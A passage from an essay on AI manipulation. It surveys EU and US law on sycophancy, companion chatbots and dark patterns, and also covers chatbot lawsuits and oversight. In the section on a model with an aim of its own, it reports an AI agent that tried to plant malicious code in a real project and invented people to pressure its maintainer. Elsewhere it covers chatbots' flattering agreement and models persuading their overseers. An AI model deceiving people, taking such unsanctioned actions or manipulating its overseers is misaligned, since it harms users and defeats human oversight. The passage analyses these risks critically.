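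Press reports suggest that OpenAI also wanted people to come back often. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, the share of users who returned each day or week became ChatGPT's main measure of success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the same investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept returning. OpenAI's own account also says that user data outweighed testers' doubts, but it doesn't single out return rates. If the reports are right, OpenAI pursued growth deliberately and sycophancy was a means to it, though not necessarily one that anyone had asked for.

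The claim that OpenAI couldn't have known is weaker. Williams and colleagues had published their warning about thumbs ratings five months earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the *Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders received many odd emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Those emails would have been easy to mistake for praise, and warnings are easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI may also have been unable to predict how several harmless-looking changes would combine. But it had discussed the general risk and had no launch test for it, which is the hardest part of the episode to excuse.

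*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a "predictable failure mode" of rewarding short-term approval. Even training for warmth can cause it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when users had stated a belief. Companies that train for warmth may not want more false agreement, but they now have even less excuse for it because they can foresee it.

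Once a company has measured the side effects of a training signal, keeping the signal is a choice. That choice is not always wrong, since feedback also exposes real faults. Meta's researchers deserve some credit for measuring roughly how much each weight reduced helpfulness and publishing the results, and they preferred the lower weight. But if a company shipped the version with the higher weight after seeing those results, it could not call the needless goodbyes an accident.

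Companies mostly have an incentive to keep such signals. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that sycophantic answers made users trust the models more. It argues that developers have little reason to reduce behaviour that increases engagement. Changing the reward or adding a launch test is therefore much better evidence of a company's intentions than an apology.

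Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer that trained the model and the deployer that wrote the lonely character are different companies. Each could honestly say its part looked harmless, much as OpenAI said of the separate changes in its April update. But the developer can test its model with the kinds of characters customers often create, and the deployer can read its logs, rewrite the character or switch to another model.

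Attorneys general from 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those records could show what the company knew and when.

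## What law and regulation require of developers and deployers

Records of what a company knew can lead to a penalty only if the company broke a rule. By December 2026, lawmakers had written both framings of AI manipulation into law. Some laws require developers of the largest models to look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Others forbid or require particular product features and apply to whoever offers the product. The European Union's AI Act does both. In the United States, the two approaches are mostly in separate laws, and families have also sued over chatbots' design.

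### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. It applies to companies that sell such systems and to those that use them, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted of the draft, so courts may interpret the ban differently.

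The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use a subliminal technique or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one. Despite the word "purposefully", the ban applies even without any intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The guidelines also cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody wrote the manipulative text.

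The technique must also distort people's behaviour by "appreciably" impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.

Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on the user, someone else or a group. Under the guidelines, whether the harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are.

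Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation" if they distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the system uses no manipulative technique.

### A guilt-inducing goodbye under Article 5

A European regulator could bring a case over a companion app that tells a user, "I'll just sit here on my own, then." The line isn't subliminal, because the user can read it. It is less clear whether the line is manipulative. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the EU ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice, and the user may see what the line is for. Deception would probably be easier to argue, because the line is probably untrue.

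The regulator could cite the experiments on manipulative farewells to prove distortion. The company could answer that those participants were new to the chatbot, that guilt did not explain why they stayed, and that the woman had all the information she needed to decide when to sleep. The company's own A/B tests on its users would be much better evidence.

The case would most likely fail on harm, because twenty minutes of lost sleep is not significant. But losing that much every night for a year would come to about 122 hours, and the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time. The regulator could also argue that the app's users are a group and that their losses should be added together. The Act leaves open whether many small harms make a significant one, as does OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The guidelines' example of a harmful companion app is far worse, because it makes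 users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour.

Article 5(1)(b) would not help the user either, unless she had a disability or was very old or very young. The guidelines don't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely. If she were 13, the regulator could rely on her age instead of proving that the line was manipulative or deceptive, but it would still have to prove distortion and significant harm.

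Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act also exempts development and testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in the real world. A laboratory can therefore train a model to be manipulative and measure how persuasive it becomes, but a company that tests six farewell messages on its customers isn't exempt.

### The European code for the largest models

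The AI Act puts separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks the models pose to society. One way to do this is to follow a code of practice published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

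The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

For each of the four risks, a developer follows much the same steps as under a voluntary safety framework, but must also report the results to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, has to show that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

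The woman with the companion app is neither a large population nor a high-stakes decision-maker, but under the code, developers should also consider a model's tendencies and how many people will use it, as well as its abilities. If a model discouraged users from leaving in millions of conversations, its developer would have good reason to include this in its assessment. A small company that pays to use the model and writes the companion's lonely character has no duties under the code.

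### Dark patterns and addictive design

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits interfaces that "deceive or manipulate" users, as quoted in the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The article covers only online platforms, meaning services that spread their users' content to the public. A private chat with an AI companion probably falls outside it, though an app with a public library of user-made characters might be partly covered. Article 25 also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

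On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* to close these gaps. The act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Article 10 would forbid traders from running interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

An annex to the leaked EU draft lists ten dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to prove harm in each case. *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on the draft by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, gives all ten. Most concern shopping and subscriptions, but three could apply to a chatbot: presenting refusal as the wrong choice, repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision, and faking a notification that someone has contacted them. A companion chatbot that argued whenever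 a user said goodbye might break the rule on reversing decisions, though a single sulky remark probably would not.

The general ban in Article 10 looks more useful against farewells because the proposal changes the definition of "transactional decisions", which consumer law protects. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. The woman's decision to stay up would therefore be protected even though she bought nothing. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 10 has no separate test of significant harm.

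*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Article 17, on addictive features, would require companies to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be foreseen to do so. The leaked draft included AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep people talking, according to 东方财富网. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission had considered requiring such features to be off by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models. Under the rule it chose, a user whose AI companion is programmed to protest when she leaves would have to find the setting that turns this off.

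The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would go further for children. Companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and normally could not reuse what a child had told them in earlier conversations. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that memory can also protect a child, for example one who mentioned suicidal thoughts the night before, and that the proposal makes an exception for safety. He also points out that the rule on dependency doesn't expressly address model training, although training may produce the behaviour.

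Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither was law in December 2026, because the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on both. The Digital Fairness Act would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force.

### Catastrophic-risk laws in California and New York

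California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and the way it comes about. A model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

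- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't list manipulation, but manipulation could still be the means of causing a harm the law covers. The law counts theft by false pretences as theft, so it would cover a model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion on its own initiative, if a court treated the swindle as one incident. A model might also manipulate people to escape its developer's control and then cause harm on that scale. The law would normally not cover a fraud in which a person used a chatbot to write the lies, because the model would be under human oversight. Swinging an election would not count, and 51 suicides by separate users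 would probably not be a single incident.

New York's legislature first passed a definition that required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's version, so it covers manipulation about as narrowly.

SB 53 requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around the company's controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement does not cover a model's deception of a lonely user.

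### State rules for companion chatbots

Since November 2025, New York law has required operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

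California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires operators to have a suicide-prevention procedure. They must disclose that the chatbot is an AI where a reasonable person might think it was human. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that they can do so without waiting for a regulator.

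Neither law would stop the sulky goodbye, because the woman knows that her companion is an AI, and she is an adult whose session lasted an hour. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision, which was the part of the bill that came closest to treating manipulation as a harm of product design.

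Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, comes much closer. From January 2027, it will require operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when users are minors. The techniques it names include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation. That describes the companion app's line almost exactly, but the rule would not protect adults.

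### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a chatbot-specific law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency has used its powers against dark patterns. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

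That same month, the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

The inquiry is a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, not an accusation. It can lead to a report or later cases, but the FTC can't use it to fine anyone or order a change to a product.

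### Two lawsuits over chatbot design

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with characters on Character.ai. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app was a defective product because its characters presented themselves as real people, it lacked adequate protections for minors, and the company had designed it to keep children emotionally involved. A product-defect claim like this depends on how the company built the product and whether it could have built it differently.

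Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

The ruling was important but limited, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, and one trial court's reasoning doesn't bind other courts. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death. Mills counts five settled wrongful-death cases.

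The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over his suicide that April (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They alleged that OpenAI had given GPT-4o a persistent memory, humanlike empathy and a tendency to agree with users, and that these features made Adam dependent on ChatGPT and drew him away from people who could have helped. They also alleged that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing. In a later version of the complaint, they accused the company of weakening its rules on self-harm so that conversations would continue.

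OpenAI denied that it had caused the death. In its November 2025 response, it said Adam had broken its terms of use and got round its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. That defence raises the question of whether a product's safeguards are adequate if a distressed teenager can get past them.

More families have sued since. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI on 16 October. One suit that does not concern dependence is over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues in that case that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

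A social media case suggests that juries can accept claims about addictive design. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a Los Angeles court held Meta and Google mainly responsible for psychological harm to a young woman who had used their platforms heavily since childhood, and awarded $6 million. Unlike endless feeds, chatbots generate the words that plaintiffs complain about, so the free-speech question may matter more in chatbot cases.

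### Comparing the remedies

| Rule | What it acts on | Whom it binds | When it acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulative or exploitative systems likely to cause significant harm | Companies that sell or use them | Once the system is on sale or in use | In force |
| EU code of practice | A model's abilities, tendencies and reach | Developers of the largest models | Before and after release | In effect; the Commission can fine under the Act |
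| Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative interfaces and addictive features | Any trader serving EU consumers | While the product is on offer | Proposal |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Risks of catastrophe by listed routes | A few large developers | Before release and after incidents | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
| SB 243 and New York's companion law | Disclosure and suicide prevention | Companion operators | While the product is on offer | In force |
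| Design-defect suits | A feature blamed for an injury | Whoever made or supplied it | After the injury | *Garcia* settled; new suits filed in October 2026 |

Testing before release is the only one of these remedies that can prevent the first injury from a new ability. It is also the only one that does much to reduce the risk from stolen weights, because thieves won't follow rules about a product's interface. But testing requirements apply to only a few developers, and none of the testing laws would require a small company that makes AI companions to change a character.

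Design rules apply to that company, and a regulator can enforce them without measuring how persuasive the model is. They work best on features that lawmakers have already seen. Lawsuits can address features that lawmakers did not anticipate, but usually only after someone has been seriously harmed. The woman who lost 20 minutes of sleep was not harmed enough for a lawyer to take her case.

### Objections and replies

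Critics say the tests of harm are too vague to obey. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category and says there is no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It argues that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading books or watching television. This is a good objection to any rule that treats engagement as an illness. It is weaker against Article 17, which mostly requires an off switch, so a company that wrongly labelled a harmless feature as addictive would lose little. A ban, or a rule that turned such features off by default, would need better evidence.

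The European Policy Centre reports that companies such as Apple, Google and TikTok have argued that existing EU law already covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees, saying that dark patterns are often already illegal, but says that making regulators prove unfairness case by case has not stopped these practices. A blacklist would spare regulators some of that work. The Commission estimates that the proposed measures would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time, and 东方财富网 puts companies' continuing costs at €678 million a year. On these figures, the benefits are about 20 times the costs, but both figures cover the whole proposal, and the savings depend heavily on how one values consumers' time.

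Free speech is a harder problem for American rules. A law that forbids a chatbot from saying it is lonely regulates speech, and some adults may want a companion that says so. Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas helps with age checks, memory and notifications, but it helps less with sulky replies to a user's goodbye, where the alleged defect is the wording. Lawmakers can more safely restrict a reply that is false and helps sell something, because American courts give misleading commercial speech no constitutional protection. They could also require companies to let adults turn off sulky replies.

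Enforcement is slow, too. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 and settled more than two years later. Garcia waited nearly two years after her son's death for a settlement that set no precedent on liability. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) reports that lawmakers and consumer groups accuse the European Commission of failing to enforce its existing digital rules. Yet companies sometimes change their products before a court orders them to. Character.ai stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. Both companies were facing lawsuits at the time, though this doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes.

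Threshold laws are weak in a different way, because developers largely test and grade themselves. The European code partly addresses this by giving the AI Office the results and the power to fine developers. But each developer proposes its own level of acceptable risk, so the code does not set a limit on manipulation. OpenAI has set no tiers for manipulation, so the AI Office would have no fixed level to hold it to.

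## Cases that one framing or both fail to catch

Most of these rules assume that a regulator can identify a model with a dangerous ability or a company that chose a harmful feature. In four kinds of cases, at least one of these is hard to identify.

### A model with an aim of its own

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented several people and used them to pressure the project's human maintainer to approve it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

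AISI ran the challenge 122 times on seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models took no such action. The conditions were unusual in that AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

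The agent may have thought the maintainer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. AISI (2026) now regards the incident as partly an alignment failure, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended.

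The incident shows that a model may try to manipulate people without being asked. It is weaker evidence of a model with its own aims, because AISI had set the final goal and the agent chose only the means. A clearer example would be a model that pursued a goal nobody had given it, such as avoiding retraining, and talked people into allowing it.

A product researcher would ask who chose the fake identities, but probably nobody did. A tendency to persuade can also arise by accident. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that extra training on harmless persuasive text made a small model attempt unprompted persuasion more often, including on harmful topics. A defender of the design framing can reply that people still chose the conditions. AISI itself lists these as open internet access, no live monitoring and no instruction against tricking people, and it is changing its procedures. Those changes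 are probably the quickest way to prevent a repeat. But this reply makes every decision to run a capable agent a design choice, and it does little to show which agents are dangerous.

Capability tests have an advantage here because they don't depend on whose aim the model is serving. If a model can't persuade a careful reviewer on behalf of a fraudster, it probably can't do so for its own ends. But safety documents rarely use the tests this way. Google classifies manipulation as misuse. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly places it among the risks in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm. Propensity tests also mostly measure what a model does under the testers' instructions, while the concern is what it does without instructions.

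The case matters for human control of AI because people decide whether to release, restrict, retrain or shut down a system based on beliefs that come partly from the system's own answers. A system that could change those beliefs could influence all the later decisions, including whether anyone investigates. Technical barriers don't remove the problem, since somebody has the authority to lift them. The system would need to convince only a few people, so its average effect on thousands of volunteers may not measure the risk at all.

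In a passage from its 2025 framework that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI accepts effective oversight by people and other AI systems as one way to show that a misaligned model can't do severe harm. That safeguard fails if the model can persuade the overseers, which is a reason to measure persuasion even if it never counts as a severe harm by itself.

The argument assumes that a model could persuade informed, suspicious people whose job is to say no. Most experiments have tested ordinary members of the public, and the maintainer in AISI's incident refused. But AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

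### An open model in someone else's hands

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then retrain the models on their own computer. Suppose a fraudster does this and uses a retrained model to talk pensioners out of their savings.

Retraining a model to be more persuasive is inexpensive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that training a model with 8 billion parameters (small by current standards) on pairs of claims and arguments raised its persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who encountered the retrained model would be more persuaded than about 62% of those who encountered the earlier version. A second kind of training, based on preferences between answers, had no measurable additional effect. The paper recommends the method for awareness campaigns and education, so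 a useful adaptation may differ little from a harmful one.

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) found that small models on ordinary hardware could produce coherent political messages in the voice of an assigned character. The models' behaviour depended more on the character than on which model was used. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they held to their assigned ideology more strongly and produced more extreme content. Software scored the messages, so the results do not show whether anyone believed them.

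A model tester would immediately recognise both the fraud and the propaganda as misuse, which capability thresholds are meant to address. But a threshold binds only the company that adopted it. If Google held back a manipulative model, the fraudster would download someone else's. Thresholds also apply mainly to the newest and largest models, and an 8-billion-parameter model would probably never come close to reaching one.

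A defender of thresholds can answer that publishing weights is a single, irreversible decision, so developers should first test how manipulative a model becomes after determined retraining. That is sensible for the next large open model, but it doesn't help with the models already on people's computers. And if Olejnik is right about how much the character matters, testing the model alone would miss much of what makes a campaign effective.

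The design framing is confusing when a fraudster adapts an open model, because there are two designers. The original developer published a general model and never saw the fraudster's script. The fraudster made all the choices that matter, so a product researcher can easily say who is to blame, but criminals don't follow rules on interfaces. The framing works much better when a legitimate company adapts the model. If a companion app company retrains an open model to sound lonely, it has chosen both the training and the product, and a regulator can hold it responsible for both.

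A charity that trained an open model on its own fundraising letters might unintentionally produce one that presses people on unrelated subjects, if the result in *Emergent Persuasion* holds for other models. The paper suggests that companies and policymakers consider disclosure rules for post-training and tests for unprompted persuasion. These measures would help in the charity's case but would do nothing about a fraudster who deliberately adapts a model to manipulate people.

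Against propaganda campaigns, Olejnik wants defenders to put less effort into restricting access to models and more into detecting and breaking up the operations. Automated characters are unusually consistent, which may give them away. Much of this work would fall to social networks, which neither a developer's threshold nor a rule about chatbot design covers. A propagandist's main difficulty is getting attention, and to get it the accounts have to appear in public, where defenders can see them too. A fraudster who messages pensioners privately, one at a time, is harder to find.

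### Users who ask to be led

Suppose the woman with the companion app asks it whether her sister is toxic. The app says yes, and that she should stop taking her sister's calls. It has answered her question without hiding anything or making her feel guilty.

Sharma and colleagues tried to measure how often something like this happens in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not really the user's own, or to actions that don't fit the user's values.

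To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small Claude model filtered out conversations that weren't relevant to the question, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each of the three measures, and the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's account of the study.

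| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

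About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one measure, compared with under 1% of those about software. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. Some people had ended relationships over theories Claude had endorsed, and others had sent messages it wrote for them and immediately regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower limit, because few people return to tell a chatbot that they regret its advice.

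Researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. That figure is less precise than it looks. When the researchers checked Opus 4.5 against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of the human's, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. If it wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases. The researchers also warn against treating the rates as precise.

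Users tended to rate these conversations above average, unless they had acted on Claude's advice and come to regret it. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this reflects a change in Claude, in its users or in who leaves ratings.

Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated". Users ask what to do, or whether they are in the wrong, and usually accept the answer. Anthropic seems right about who starts the exchange, but the conclusion is also convenient for the company, which trained Claude to oblige. The most common way Claude could distort beliefs was flattering agreement, which comes from training as well as from what users want.

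A persuasion experiment would miss most cases in which a model reinforces a belief the user already holds, because researchers in such an experiment give the model a position to argue for. Suppose someone starts a conversation 90% sure that a colleague is stalking them and leaves 99% sure after the model simply agrees. A model with very little ability to persuade could have this effect just as well as the most persuasive one.

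A product researcher wouldn't find an obstacle, a fake countdown or a guilt trip either. A defender of the design framing could reply that obliging the user is a default, and that the company could have Claude ask what the user cares about before it judges the user's sister. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly check individual exchanges and so may miss patterns that build up over time. It proposes studying users over longer periods and teaching people to notice when they are handing over their judgement.

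Changing the default has a drawback, because adults are entitled to ask for a straight opinion. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. They also accept that inviting someone to reflect on their values could delay help in an emergency. Regret doesn't reliably separate good deference from bad, because the people who had adopted false beliefs mostly didn't regret it.

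### A slight slant in a close vote

In a hypothetical referendum, 40 million people vote. Without influence from chatbots, No would win by 50.1% to 49.9%, a lead of 80,000 votes. These figures and those that follow are assumptions.

During the campaign, 20 million of the voters each discuss the question ten times with the same chatbot, making 200 million conversations. Its answers are accurate and cover both sides, but they usually put the case for Yes first and give it a little more room. On balance, this moves one of these voters in 400 from No to Yes:

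20,000,000 ÷ 400 = 50,000 votes

Each of those votes moves from No to Yes, so the gap changes by 100,000 and Yes wins by 20,000. Only one vote has changed for every 4,000 conversations.

The same can happen in a market. If 30 million people ask a chatbot where to put their savings, and its tendency to name one fund first leads one in 100 of them to invest $2,000 there, the fund gains 300,000 × $2,000 = $600 million. In a small market, that could decide which of two equally good funds survives, even though the savers may not have lost any money.

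Neither outcome meets a threshold. A changed referendum result is not a death or a financial loss, and changing one voter in 400 falls short of the substantial change in beliefs and behaviour that Google's level requires. An ordinary persuasion test would not find the slant either. Researchers comparing how two groups voted would need about 1.25 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a percentage point. An auditor looking for dark patterns would find only balanced, accurate answers.

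OpenAI's 2023 framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified. Mowshowitz objects that the 2025 version replaced it with a plan to revise the framework once such dangers are identified. A slant of this kind might be discovered only after the votes were counted, if at all.

The main argument against the example is that voters who hear the case for Yes from a chatbot may hear the case for No from newspapers, relatives, the No campaign or a rival chatbot. The effects of a conversation also fade over the following months, and Linch doubts that persuasion is nearly as strong in the real world as in experiments. If all this removed four-fifths of the effect, only 10,000 votes would change, and No would still win by 60,000. On those figures, the slant would change the result only in an extremely close vote.

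This objection is strong as long as people still consult the other sources and those sources lean in different directions. It would be weaker if the leading chatbots shared a slant, perhaps because they learned from much the same text, or if people asked a chatbot instead of reading a newspaper. Democracies tolerate slanted newspapers that reach millions of voters, but the other side can read those newspapers and respond. A chatbot's answers are private, so the No campaign might never learn what it had to rebut.

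A defender of the design framing would say that this is easy to fix. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, swap the two sides in the wording, and record which side comes first and which gets more space. The test needs neither volunteers nor access to the company's records. It would reveal the slant but not how many votes the slant had changed, and the company would then have to decide whether to correct the slant.
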